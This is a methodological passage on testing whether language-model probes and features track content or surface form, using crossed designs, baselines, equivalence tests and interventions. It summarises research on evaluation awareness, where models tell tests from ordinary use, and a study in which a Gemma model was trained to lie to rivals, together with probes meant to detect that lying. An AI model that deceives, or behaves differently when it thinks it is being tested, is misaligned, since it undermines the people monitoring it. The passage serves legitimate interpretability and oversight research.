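The training prompts lie on one diagonal of the grid, where content and form coincide, and the test prompts lie on the other, where they conflict. She trains on 100 prompts of each training kind, and the probe classifies all 200 correctly. Here are three invented outcomes on the test prompts:

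| What the probe follows | Losses in lists called "loss" | Gains in tables called "loss" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 97 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 96.5% |
| Form | 3 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 4% |
| A mixture | 88 of 100 | 84 of 100 | 52% |

An accuracy of 4% is far worse than guessing and shows that the probe reliably detects tables. The probe with 52% accuracy labels 172 of the 200 prompts a loss, because either a loss or a table is enough to trigger it. A probe that responds only when both are present would label almost nothing a loss and would also score about 50%. Overall accuracy can't distinguish either of these probes from guessing, so the researcher should report the two test cells separately.

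Changing only the form, such as moving a loss from a table to a list, compares just two of the four combinations of content and form. Changing the content within the table adds a third. The fourth, in which both change, shows whether the effect of content depends on form, as it does for the minus-sign feature in the first portfolio example.

### Tests that look like exams

Some researchers claim that language models can tell a test from ordinary use, an ability they call evaluation awareness. Part of the evidence comes from probes that separate benchmark questions from users' requests. But benchmark questions also have a characteristic layout, such as four lettered options. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied the type of prompt (benchmark question or user request) and its layout independently.

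She trained a probe on last-token activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using benchmark questions and chatbot requests of matched length. For the conflicting cells, a language model rewrote requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, and opening lines from a dialogue benchmark, MuTual, stood in for casually worded evaluations. The table shows the share of prompts that the probe called evaluations at layer 24:

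| Trained on | Benchmark questions | Casual evaluations | Casual requests | Requests in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two coinciding cells | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four cells | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe tracked format almost completely. A style change would not have revealed this, because the probe classified almost none of the academic-tone requests without the benchmark layout as evaluations. It also classified 0% of the casual evaluations as evaluations, but this is weaker evidence, since the first line of a dialogue gives little sign that anyone is testing the model.

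Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the underlying context. But its training and test prompts came from the same four sources, and with thousands of activations a linear classifier can usually separate four clusters however they are labelled. The probe may have learned that MuTual lines and benchmark questions share a label without detecting anything they have in common. It classified none of 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluations, although all of them are test prompts. Training on some sources and testing on others would be a fairer test.

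### Feature strength

In 2026, researchers tested which of two text properties classifiers learn when both distinguish the training examples. They tested 663 pairs drawn from 37 properties, including language, code, tone and lying. For one pair, they trained classifiers to separate Spanish code from English prose, then tested them on Spanish prose and English code. A fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B classified the test texts by language rather than by whether they were code.

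They scored each contest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. If a classifier favours the language-based answer by 20 to 1 on Spanish prose and by 3 to 1 on English code, the log-odds are 3.0 and 1.1, with an average of 2.05. They then gave each property a single number, its strength, and used least squares to make the differences fit all the contests as closely as possible:

average log-odds for A over B ≈ strength of A − strength of B

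The strengths work much like chess ratings. When the researchers left a pair out of the fit, the strengths still predicted that pair's winner 96.5% of the time with probes and 92.4% with fine-tuning.

For probes, a short calculation explains what makes a property strong. Let **a** be the average difference in activations between Spanish and English texts, and **b** the average difference between code and prose. The two training classes differ by **a** + **b**, and a strongly regularised linear probe (one whose training keeps its weights small) points roughly in that direction. Spanish prose lies at (**a** − **b**)/2 from the centre of the grid, so its score is

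(**a** + **b**) · (**a** − **b**)/2 = (|**a**|² − |**b**|²)/2

If **a** has length 3 and **b** has length 2, the score is 2.5, and the probe groups Spanish prose with Spanish code. The probe tracks whichever property changes the activations more, whatever the researcher intended the label to mean. The measured strengths fit this account well.

Lying was among the weakest properties, so a probe trained on data where lies coincide with an emotional tone will probably track the tone. Making the weaker property more extreme, for example by making every sentence false, moved the probes' log-odds by only 0.22 on average, compared with typical margins of 5 to 20 when one property clearly dominated.

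Fine-tuning often favoured different properties from the probes, particularly exact marks such as a random string planted once in the passage. The probes used activations averaged over the whole passage, so one string among 200 tokens hardly changes the average. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights and may teach it to carry information about the string forward to the token where it answers. The researchers suggest a similar explanation but did not establish it, though activation differences at the answering token did correlate better with fine-tuning strength (0.85) than differences averaged over the passage (0.63).

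These results are provisional. AI agents did most of the coding, and the researchers think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, though they are about 80% confident in the overall picture. The strengths also depend on how heavily the language model that wrote the passages expressed each property.

### When truth coincides with the expected answer

*The Truth Was Never Gone* uses a task in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival, so the answer the task calls for coincides with the bit only when the model is answering an ally.

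| Listener | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

On ally trials, the last two columns are identical, so training a probe on these trials to detect the truth is the same procedure as training it to detect the prescribed answer. The paper calls this perfect aliasing.

In the ally trials, the prescribed answer is always the true one, so only changing the listener to a rival can show which of the two a feature tracks. Rewording the ally's question or moving the sentence that states the bit changes neither the truth nor the prescribed answer, so a feature that tracks either one should stay the same. Flipping the bit changes both. A feature for the prescribed answer could therefore have a surface effect of zero and a large content effect, and still be mislabeled as a feature for the truth.

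On rival trials the two labels are opposites, so a probe's AUC for the truth and its AUC for the prescribed answer add up to 1. A truth AUC near zero therefore means the probe ranks the trials almost perfectly in reverse, not that the information is missing.

This happened with a Gemma-2-9B model trained with rewards to lie to rivals, which it did on every rival trial. Across three training runs, probes fitted on ally trials had an average truth AUC of 0.006 on rival trials. Probes fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. From the first result alone, a reader might conclude that the model had stopped representing the truth, but the second shows that the truth could still be decoded from its activations.

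Probes trained on ally trials don't always track the prescribed answer. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, such probes had truth AUCs of 0.815 and 0.969. For one prompt given to Llama-3.1-8B, a probe fitted on that prompt and one fitted on a reference prompt were both perfect on ally trials but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials.

Mixed training works because the prescribed answer matches the truth label on ally trials but is its opposite on rival trials. A linear probe therefore can't recover the truth label from the prescribed answer, even if it also uses the listener's role, because no weighted sum of the two can reproduce that pattern.

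The mixed probes also had about twice as many training examples, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from separating the labels. Their success also does not show that they detect truth in general, because they may read a copy of the bit stated in the prompt. In a variant where Gemma had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities, a new mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, which counts against simple copying in that variant. But directions learned from stated bits had an AUC as low as 0.282 on inferred bits, so the original direction does not track truth across both tasks.

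### Grammatical nonsense

Linguists have long separated structure from meaning with sentences such as Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" (1957), which is grammatical but makes no sense. Such sentences can also test syntax probes, which predict grammatical links between words, such as a verb and its subject. Linked words are usually related in meaning too, as "chef" and "baked" are. In this test, structure is the content that the probes are claimed to track, and meaning is the property that occurs with it.

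Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, trained two kinds of probe on ordinary sentences and tested them on "Jabberwocky" sentences, in which invented words replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. The share of syntactic links found by one kind of probe fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. BERT's lead over a baseline that ignores the words shrank by 53% with the other kind.

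Maudslay and Cotterell concluded that the probes rely partly on meaning, but they drew no conclusion about the models. A probe trained on ordinary text may use meaning even if the model also represents structure separately. They suggested training probes on nonsense as well, but they did not have enough invented words to do this.

The models had also never encountered the invented words, which could explain part of the drop. In *The Banana-Exporting Casino Imprisoned the Neutron*, Chervenak avoided this problem by building nonsense sentences from real English words. The share of correct links fell from 76.4% to 52.4%. On 68 sentences that two human raters agreed had kept their structure, it fell from 78.2% to 56.6%. Chervenak notes that this drop is larger than BERT's on Jabberwocky sentences, but the Jabberwocky figure comes from a different kind of probe.

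In *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023) replaced words only with others that occur in the same grammatical context, and the drops were much smaller. For English, the share of words that the probe attached correctly fell 3.8 points from 74.2% for multilingual BERT, and 5.5 points from 58.9% for mGPT, which processes text only from left to right. The largest drop in any of the five languages was 12.6 points, for mGPT in Arabic. Arps and colleagues conclude that the probe learns syntax independently of meaning.

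They suspect that the nonsense sentences in earlier work were often ungrammatical. Their raters accepted between 73% and 87% of the new sentences, depending on the language, and at most 36% of those from an older method. But Maudslay and Cotterell used a different method, and Chervenak's result still held on the sentences the raters had approved. Chervenak also chose the least related words from ten candidate sentences, which makes the test harsher. The probes differed as well, so it is still unclear how large a drop the loss of meaning causes.

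Nonsense sentences remove the cue from meaning but don't make it conflict with the grammar. The two do conflict in "The vet near the dog barked", because meaning links "barked" to "dog" while its grammatical subject is "vet". *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) used conflicting sentences to test the behaviour of fine-tuned RoBERTa models, not their activations. Each of its 20 tasks paired a grammatical property, such as a main verb ending in "-ing", with a surface one, such as containing the word "the". The two properties agreed in the training data, except in 0.1% to 1% of examples in some runs, and conflicted in the test. RoBERTa only eventually acquired a preference for the grammatical properties.

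### Holding out words and topics

Researchers can also keep some words or topics out of a probe's training data. Waldis, Hou and Gurevych (2024), in *Dive into the Chasm*, trained probes on arguments about some topics, such as gun control, and tested them on others. They compared the results with those from training and testing on the same topics, using F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall. Across eight models, average F1 was lower on new topics by 0.5 points for parts of speech, 1.2 for grammatical links, 4.5 for named entities and 11.0 for whether an argument was for or against its topic.

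By this measure, part-of-speech probes hardly depend on topic. But on words absent from their training data, they scored about 14 to 16 points below their overall result. Changing the topic did not reveal this weakness because common words occur in every topic, and only 19% of the test cases involved unseen words. The drop may not be entirely due to the probes memorising words, since unseen words also tend to be rare and therefore harder.

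Topic can also explain an apparently semantic feature. In *Topic aware probing*, Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2024) studied whether BERT and RoBERTa distinguish idioms from literal uses, such as blowing one's own trumpet and blowing a real one. They found that this ability depends mainly on topic. In a text about an orchestra, the trumpet is probably real, so a probe can often classify the phrase correctly from the topic alone.

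Testing on held-out data can separate content from form only if the two don't occur together in the same way in that data. Testing the loss probe on new companies would not help if their losses still appeared in tables and their gains in lists.

### When the conflicting cells are hard to write

Putting an ordinary request in benchmark format is harder than describing a loss in a list. Devbunova had to leave out requests that did not suit the format, and some of the first rewrites contained filled-in answers. The probe classified 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluations before she removed the answers, and 94% to 95% afterwards. Rewriting can also add a third property, the rewriter's style. If a language model rewrites only the cells where content and form conflict, its style appears only in those cells, so it is better to put all four cells through the same rewriter.

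In the feature-strength experiments, a language model wrote most of the passages to specification, and only three of the 666 possible pairs could not form a valid grid. Many of the combinations would rarely occur naturally, so a probe's failure on them may be weak evidence of how it would perform on ordinary text.

Some conflicts arise without any rewriting. Kumar's models sometimes answered correctly when told to lie, which produced cases where the instruction conflicted with the truth of the answer.

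If only one conflicting cell is available, a researcher can add it to the training data. In the feature-strength experiments, adding it corrected the classifier on the fourth, unseen cell in 69% of pairs. This method consistently failed when the coinciding property was more than about 12.7 log-odds stronger than the intended one.

Sometimes no text can completely separate content from form. For example, a prompt that reports a loss must mark it somehow, whether with a minus sign, parentheses, the word "loss" or something else. The researcher can vary the marking and train on some versions while testing on others. But if every available loss has a minus sign and no gain does, the data support only the label "loss written with a minus sign".

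## How to design and report a check

Most of the studies described so far leave out a control that another includes. Some change the form of a text but never its content. Others change both but do not measure how well word counts alone would do, and most report averages that could hide a rare failure. Here are twelve of them side by side:

| Study | Surface change | Strength | Content change | Baseline or comparison | Unit of analysis | Average or worst case | Features or behaviour |
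|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barton and colleagues | None (reading position varied) | – | No | 25 variables, word counts | Market day | Average | Features of a stand-in model |
| Zhu and colleagues | Names and dates masked | Every identifier | No | Real names and dates | Trading run | Median | Behaviour |
| Shi and colleagues | 12 table edits | Four graded levels | Yes | Same question unedited | Edited or source question | Average | Behaviour |
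| Dong and colleagues | Row and column order | Random to optimised | No | Original order | Question | Both | Behaviour |
| Mei and Ma | Wrappers, added text, local edits | Mild to strong | No | Random features | Prompt | Average | Features |
| Devbunova | Benchmark or casual format | Full rewrite | Yes, crossed with form | Probe trained on all four cells | Prompt | Average | Features |
| Mishra and colleagues | Four registers | Full rewrite | Yes | Textbook prose | Question | Average | Features |
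| Cho and colleagues | Added opening phrase | Very mild | Yes | Original wording | Answer | Average | Features |
| Zolfaghari | Reworded questions | Three kinds | Only as two fine-tuned copies | Shuffled labels, answer length | Question | Average | Features |
| Haller and colleagues | Typing errors to translation | Graded by perplexity | Yes | Model's own true/false judgement | Statement | Average | Both |
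| Tian and colleagues | New texts like the examples | Set by the examples | No | Human ratings | Feature | Average | Features |
| Huang and colleagues | Paraphrase | Full sentence | Unrelated texts only | Paraphrases of other texts | Active unit on one text | Average | Features |

Nearly all the studies in the table change one aspect of form at a time. Only one includes a word-count baseline, and that study edited no text. The edits range from adding "Simply put" to rewriting the whole text, so calling a result "robust" means little unless the study also reports how strong its edits were. Results would be easier to compare if studies reported the share of tokens changed and the rise in perplexity.

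The benchmark by Shi and colleagues shows why a check needs content changes even when it measures only behaviour. Besides twelve harmless edits, it includes seven that delete or contradict data the question depends on, so the model should refuse or ask for clarification. The harmless edits affected Claude Sonnet 5 the least, but GPT-5.5 was the best at detecting the harmful ones, and it still averaged only 24.21%, with full credit for a justified refusal and half credit for a partial one. A model that always computes some answer can look stable for much the same reason that the constant feature does.

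### The procedure

A check that avoids these gaps has six steps:

1. Write down the claim, the changes that should leave the feature alone and the changes that should move it.
2. Fix the feature, layer, reading position, threshold and margin.
3. Generate the edits and verify that the meaning survived.
4. Run the surface changes, content changes, lexical baseline and random features on the same prompts.
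5. Combine the surface changes.
6. Repeat the test on new prompts.

For the invented portfolio, the claim might be: "At layer 18, at the colon after 'Decision', feature F is higher when some position has an unrealised loss above $5,000 than when none does. Changing the tickers, row order, layout or wording of the instruction makes no difference." The researcher should also say which cases the claim does not cover, such as prompts in French.

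Step 2 matters because results can depend on the layer, as Kumar's did, and a researcher who tries many settings will usually find one that works. Barton and colleagues end their study of trading agents with 17 rules, each traced to a retraction or failed claim of their own. One is to preregister the range of settings or report the entire sweep. They had tried 35 overlapping definitions of a trading signal and found one whose result was clearly above zero, which they now think is what chance would produce. With 35 independent tests at the 5% level, at least one false positive turns up about 83% of the time, though their figure would be lower because overlapping definitions are not independent. A researcher who reads a feature at 26 layers and three positions has 78 settings to choose from. She can either choose a setting on one set of prompts and test it on another, or publish all 78 results.

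### Checking that the meaning survived

The most thorough example of step 3 comes from a benchmark of models' answers, not of their features. Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUKE*, had GPT-4o make 17 kinds of edit, from spelling mistakes to a change of dialect, and tested how models' performance changed on six tasks. For the four classification tasks, they filtered the edits as follows:

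1. A program computes the Levenshtein distance between the two versions, which is the number of single characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. It discards edits that changed more than expected.
2. Four paid annotators see the instruction and both texts, and judge whether the edit follows the instruction and reads fluently. Control questions taken from other kinds of edit expose careless annotators.
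3. Annotators label the edited text for the task, for example as a positive or negative review, without knowing the original label. If they choose "Neutral" or "Not sure", the edit is dropped.

In the second step, annotators accepted 93% of the casual rewrites, 76% of the changes from active to passive voice and 50% of the "derivation" edits. The paper describes derivation as replacing a simple word with one that has a prefix or suffix, but the annotation page it reproduces gives the reverse instruction, which may explain some of the rejections.

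The third step shows that an edit's name does not determine whether it changes the content. Negating part of a review changed its sentiment in 53% of cases. In 82% of cases, swapping two people's grammatical roles changed which of them a pronoun referred to. When an edit changed the correct answer, Otmakhova and colleagues kept the edit and updated the answer, but they rejected edits that left no clear answer. In one arithmetic problem, GPT-4o changed some "blue birds" to "sprat birds", using an invented word, which left no way to tell how many blue birds there were.

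The annotation cost 7,233 euros for about 6,800 accepted edits, or roughly one euro each, so annotating a few hundred prompts is affordable. But the question annotators answer has to match the feature's label. A rewrite can keep a review positive but lose the reason for the praise, and it would still pass the third step. For the portfolio, annotators should read only the edited prompt and answer "Does any position have an unrealised loss above $5,000?" They could also answer a second question about how alarmed the text sounds, since a casual rewrite may also change the tone.

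Keeping annotators blind to the original, as in FLUKE's third step, prevents them from reading the expected answer into the edit. The experts who checked the edits for Shi and colleagues saw each edit's full history, which makes construction errors easier to spot but also makes it easier to agree with the intended answer. It also helps to include some edits known to be wrong. Tian and colleagues mixed in passages written for other features, and annotators rated all of them unrelated or only weakly related, so they were evidently paying attention.

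A language model can do the labelling more cheaply. *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, the source of the feature-strength experiments, used one Claude model to write the passages and another to label each property separately, using that property's definition. The researchers only spot-checked the passages and name this pipeline as their biggest concern. For tables, a program can do part of the work by extracting the records from both versions and comparing them.

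### Content changes that word counts cannot detect

The content changes should include reducing the amount from 8,400 dollars to 84 and changing the loss to a gain. The researcher should make both changes in every layout, as in the two-by-two design.

At least one content change should keep the same words. *TEmBed-T* (2026), a benchmark of numerical representations of tables, points out that a shuffled table contains the same tokens as the original, so a method that only counts words passes a row-reordering test perfectly. It therefore adds a table in which each column keeps its values, but values that shared a row no longer do. For a label such as "Exxon is losing money", swapping XOM and KO likewise changes the content but keeps the same words.

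### Baselines, random features and null runs

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls the score of a lexical baseline the floor and uses it to measure how much a probe adds:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the best score anyone could reach from the full input, often taken to be 1. Garg computed floors for four published sets of probes. One set included truth probes trained on number comparisons and tested on statements about Spanish–English translation. A text classifier that counted short sequences of characters and words set the floor at 0.49. The probes scored 0.97, so they recovered (0.97 − 0.49) ÷ (1 − 0.49), or 94%, of the available range. Another set predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations. Those probes scored between 0.94 and 0.98, but the text classifier scored nearly as well, between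 0.92 and 0.98, because the role-played conversations had been written to reveal these attributes.

When the floor is high on a set of prompts, a feature's accuracy on them is no evidence of whether it tracks content or wording, and the researcher needs prompts whose words are less informative. Garg recommends choosing the baseline before looking at the probe's scores. Barton and colleagues have a similar rule for trading signals, which must improve on a concrete baseline. Three of their apparent discoveries failed because they only re-encoded variables the agent could already see.

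Comparing F with random features shows whether its result is unusual. Suppose F has a surface effect of 0.7 and a content effect of 3.0. If 100 features chosen at random from those active about as often as F have similar values, the prompts or edits are probably responsible for the result.

Barton and colleagues also require a permutation null for every comparison. The researcher shuffles the labels "loss" and "no loss" among the prompts, repeats the analysis many times and checks how often the shuffled data produce a result as good as the real one. Each repeat has to include the search for the feature, because with 20 prompts of each kind and 10,000 uninformative features, the best feature will typically reach an AUC of about 0.85 by chance. If the researcher shuffled the labels only after choosing that feature, this chance result would look significant.

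Null controls rule out only the errors they are designed to detect. In Zolfaghari's study, probes trained on shuffled labels scored between 0.495 and 0.500, and a probe that used only answer length scored between 0.487 and 0.522. Neither control could detect the changes that fine-tuning itself makes to the activations.

The simplest null is to run identical copies. When Barton and colleagues gave agents byte-identical prompt templates, the agents' profits differed by about $3,500, so they treat any smaller difference between templates as noise. In another test, they replayed the same trading scenarios three times with some randomness in word choice and required the agents to trade each time. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of coin or direction in 35% of cases, and two Qwen models did so in 90% to 95%. A ticker swap that changed 90% of those Qwen models' decisions would therefore not be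 evidence that the ticker affected them.

Computing activations involves no random sampling, so running the same prompt twice should give the same reading, apart from small rounding differences. If the readings differ by more than that, the likely cause is a bug, such as padding that shifts the reading to another token.

### Why "no significant difference" is not invariance

Suppose a ticker swap raises feature F by 0.12 on average, and the shifts on individual prompts have a standard deviation of 0.9. The content effect, measured on earlier prompts, is 3.0. The researcher has set her margin at a tenth of that, 0.3, and considers any smaller average shift too small to matter.

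An ordinary significance test asks whether the average shift differs from zero. If she tests too few prompts, she will find no significant difference even when the feature moves a lot. An equivalence test puts the burden of proof the other way round. It consists of two one-sided tests, one to rule out an average shift of −0.3 or lower and one to rule out a shift of +0.3 or higher. If both succeed at the 5% level, the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −0.3 and +0.3. (The interval is 90% because each test leaves out 5% at one end.) The standard error is 0.9 divided by the square root of the number of prompts:

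| | 200 prompts | 20 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Standard error | 0.064 | 0.201 |
| p-value for a difference from zero | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| 90% interval | 0.015 to 0.225 | −0.23 to 0.47 |
| Equivalence within ±0.3 | Shown | Not shown |

Neither shift is significant at the 5% level, but only the larger test rules out a shift of 0.3. The smaller test looks more reassuring because its p-value is higher, but its result is compatible with a shift of 0.4. With 2,000 prompts, the same shift would be highly significant but still well within the equivalence margin. If the true shift is 0.12, a researcher needs about 155 prompts for an 80% chance of showing equivalence.

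These calculations use the difference on each prompt. Comparing the feature's average on the original prompts with its average on the edited ones, as if the two sets were unrelated, would widen the interval by including the variation between portfolios. If the feature's standard deviation across portfolios is 2.5, the interval with 200 prompts becomes −0.29 to 0.53, which is too wide to show equivalence. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses the paired version of the test for this reason.

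The surface effect is much larger than the average shift because it uses absolute values. If the shifts are roughly normal, the surface effect is about 0.72 here, and F shifts by more than 0.3 on about three quarters of the prompts. So the equivalence test shows only that the swap does not systematically raise or lower F, which can still change on individual prompts. Whether those changes matter depends on the threshold. The threshold is halfway between the average loss and the average gain, which puts it 1.5 below the average loss, and about 4% of shifts are large enough to move a typical loss prompt across it. A report should therefore give the average shift, the surface effect and the number of prompts that cross the threshold.

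### Choosing the margin

Whether a test finds equivalence can depend entirely on the margin. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language models by their prediction error. With a margin of 0.02, five pairs were equivalent, and with 0.03 all ten were. As a negative control, it included a model with a different design, whose error was lower by 0.033 (interval 0.025 to 0.041). The paper also lists a third, "generous" margin of 0.05, at which that control would count as equivalent. Running a known content change through the same test, such as changing a loss to a gain in the text, guards against this. If that change also comes out as equivalent, the margin is too wide.

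A margin needs a reason that is independent of the result. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of 5 percentage points because the differences that matter in that study are 30 to 48 points, and it repeats the test at 3 and 7 points. Without such a reason, one can still report the smallest margin the data would support. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports these figures as exclusion bounds, not as evidence of equivalence. With 20 prompts, the bound is 0.47, so the researcher could write that she has ruled out an average shift of 0.47 or more, but that the test of invariance is inconclusive.

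### Why variants of one prompt are not independent

To get from 20 prompts to 200 cheaply, a researcher might write ten ticker swaps for each. But if F reacts strongly to one portfolio, perhaps because its losing position is in an unusual industry, it will probably react strongly to all ten versions. With a correlation of 0.8 between the shifts of variants of the same prompt, the variance of the average is larger than for independent prompts by a factor of

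1 + (10 − 1) × 0.8 = 8.2

The 200 readings then carry about as much information as 24 independent ones. The 90% interval runs from about −0.20 to 0.44, so the result does not show equivalence. Wrongly treating the readings as independent would have made the interval just over a third as wide.

The remedy is to average the results across each prompt's variants and treat each prompt as one observation, or to resample whole prompts when computing the interval. In trading data, all positions opened on one day face the same market, so Barton and colleagues use the market day as their unit. They found that intervals based on single positions were about 2.5 times too narrow. For a claim about models in general, the unit is the model. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) compares two types of probe on ten models, averaging over repeated runs and counting each model once.

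The same grouping applies when training a probe. If one version of a question is in the training data and another is in the test data, the probe may succeed by recognising the question. Zolfaghari found such leakage in a control experiment and fixed it by keeping all versions of each question on the same side of the split.

If some prompts have more variants than others, they dominate the average. Shi and colleagues therefore also report a loss of accuracy that is averaged within each source question first.

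### Combined changes and new prompts

A feature can pass every surface change separately but fail when two occur together. For example, F might detect the losing position from either a familiar ticker or its usual place in the first row. It would still work if only the ticker or only the row order changed, but would fail if both did. With four surface changes, testing all six pairs and all four changes together adds only seven conditions. If a user could choose the order or wording, the researcher should also search for the worst version, as Dong and colleagues did with row orders.

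The final test uses new portfolios, with companies, layouts and paraphrases not used in the earlier steps. Researchers should fix the number of prompts in advance, because checking the result after every batch and stopping when it looks good produces false findings. Barton and colleagues kept recomputing one p-value as data arrived, and it went from 0.0067 to 0.19 and then to 0.0277.

### A results table and how to word the result

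Here is what a report on F might contain. All the numbers are invented, and each row uses the same 200 new portfolios with a large loss. The researcher decided beforehand that F passes a surface change if the 90% interval lies within ±0.3 and at most ten prompts cross the threshold. (Ten out of 200 would put the true share below 9% with 95% confidence.)

| Change | Average shift (90% interval) | Average absolute shift | Prompts that cross the threshold | Result |
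|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) | 0.00 | 0 | As expected |
| Ticker swap | 0.12 (0.015 to 0.225) | 0.72 | 7 | Pass |
| Row reordering | −0.05 (−0.14 to 0.04) | 0.64 | 7 | Pass |
| Style change | 0.22 (0.11 to 0.33) | 0.74 | 6 | Inconclusive |
| Table becomes list | −1.40 (−1.53 to −1.27) | 1.51 | 93 | Fail |
| Ticker swap and row reordering | −0.62 (−0.74 to −0.50) | 0.95 | 38 | Fail |
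| Loss becomes gain, in the table | −3.00 (−3.12 to −2.88) | 3.00 | 187 | Responds |
| Loss cut to $84, in the table | −2.70 (−2.82 to −2.58) | 2.70 | 177 | Responds |
| Loss becomes gain, in the list | −1.60 (−1.72 to −1.48) | 1.65 | 108 | Responds about half as much |

In the text around the table, the researcher should name the model, layer and reading position, describe how annotators checked the edits, and give the scores of the lexical baseline and the random features on the same prompts. The researcher should also report how many features and settings they tried before choosing F.

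One could report these results as a partial pass: "In portfolios laid out as tables, F responds to large unrealised losses, and its response does not shift systematically when tickers are swapped or rows are reordered. It does shift when both changes occur together and when the table becomes a list. The result for style is inconclusive." The label should then be narrower, for example "large loss in a table with a familiar layout".

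A complete report of a passed check would read: "F falls by 3.0 when a large loss becomes a gain. Under each of the four surface changes and their combinations, F shifts by no more than 0.3 on average, and at most 5% of prompts cross the threshold. These results hold for English prompts about portfolios of three to ten positions. We did not test whether the model uses F." Leaving out the range of prompts would turn a result about portfolios into a claim about losses in general.

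For the minus-sign feature from the first portfolio example, the report would read, "The feature changes more when losses appear in parentheses than when a loss becomes a gain. The data do not support the label 'large unrealised loss', and the feature's values match the number of minus signs." An inconclusive result for the style change is different from a failure and calls for more prompts rather than a new label.

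### Repeating an intervention across forms

Passing every test would show only that F varies with large losses. The model might compute F and never use it in its decision, as happened with the realised and paper losses in *Representation Without Control*. *A necessity check for linear safety probes* warns that a probe can score well, and change behaviour when a researcher pushes the model along its direction, yet still read something other than what the model relies on. It recommends also deleting the direction and treating a confidence interval for the effect that includes zero as a warning sign. That warning can be false, because other parts of the network may restore the deleted signal.

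An intervention in one layout leaves open whether the model uses the feature in others. To find out, the researcher can lower F to its usual level for a gain in every form of the prompt and record how likely the model is to sell. As a control, she changes the activations by the same amount in a random direction. The results might look like this (again with invented numbers):

| Form of the prompt | Chance of selling, no change | F lowered to its gain level | Random direction |
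|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| Table with swapped ticker | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| List | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The model sells about equally often in all three forms, so its behaviour alone would suggest that it handles them the same way. The intervention, however, suggests that F drives the decision in tables and something else drives it in lists. Part of this contrast comes from the size of the change. F is already 1.4 lower in lists, so lowering it to its gain level takes a change of 1.6 there, compared with 3.0 in tables. Lowering F by 3.0 in both forms would show whether the contrast remains.

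A stricter test moves the feature's value from one form to another. The researcher takes F's value from a list that contains a large loss and inserts it while the model processes a table that contains a gain. For comparison, the researcher does the same with a value from another table that contains a loss. If the value from the list raises the chance of selling about as much as the value from the table, the rest of the network responds to F the same way whichever form the value came from. If only values from tables have this effect, F may be two different signals that happen to share a direction.

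The researcher should also measure what else the intervention changes. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) found that features typically responded to only one concept, but steering a single feature often affected many. If lowering F makes the model less likely to sell, the model may no longer register the loss, or it may have become less likely to trade at all. Repeating the intervention on portfolios without a loss, and recording purchases as well as sales, would help distinguish these explanations.
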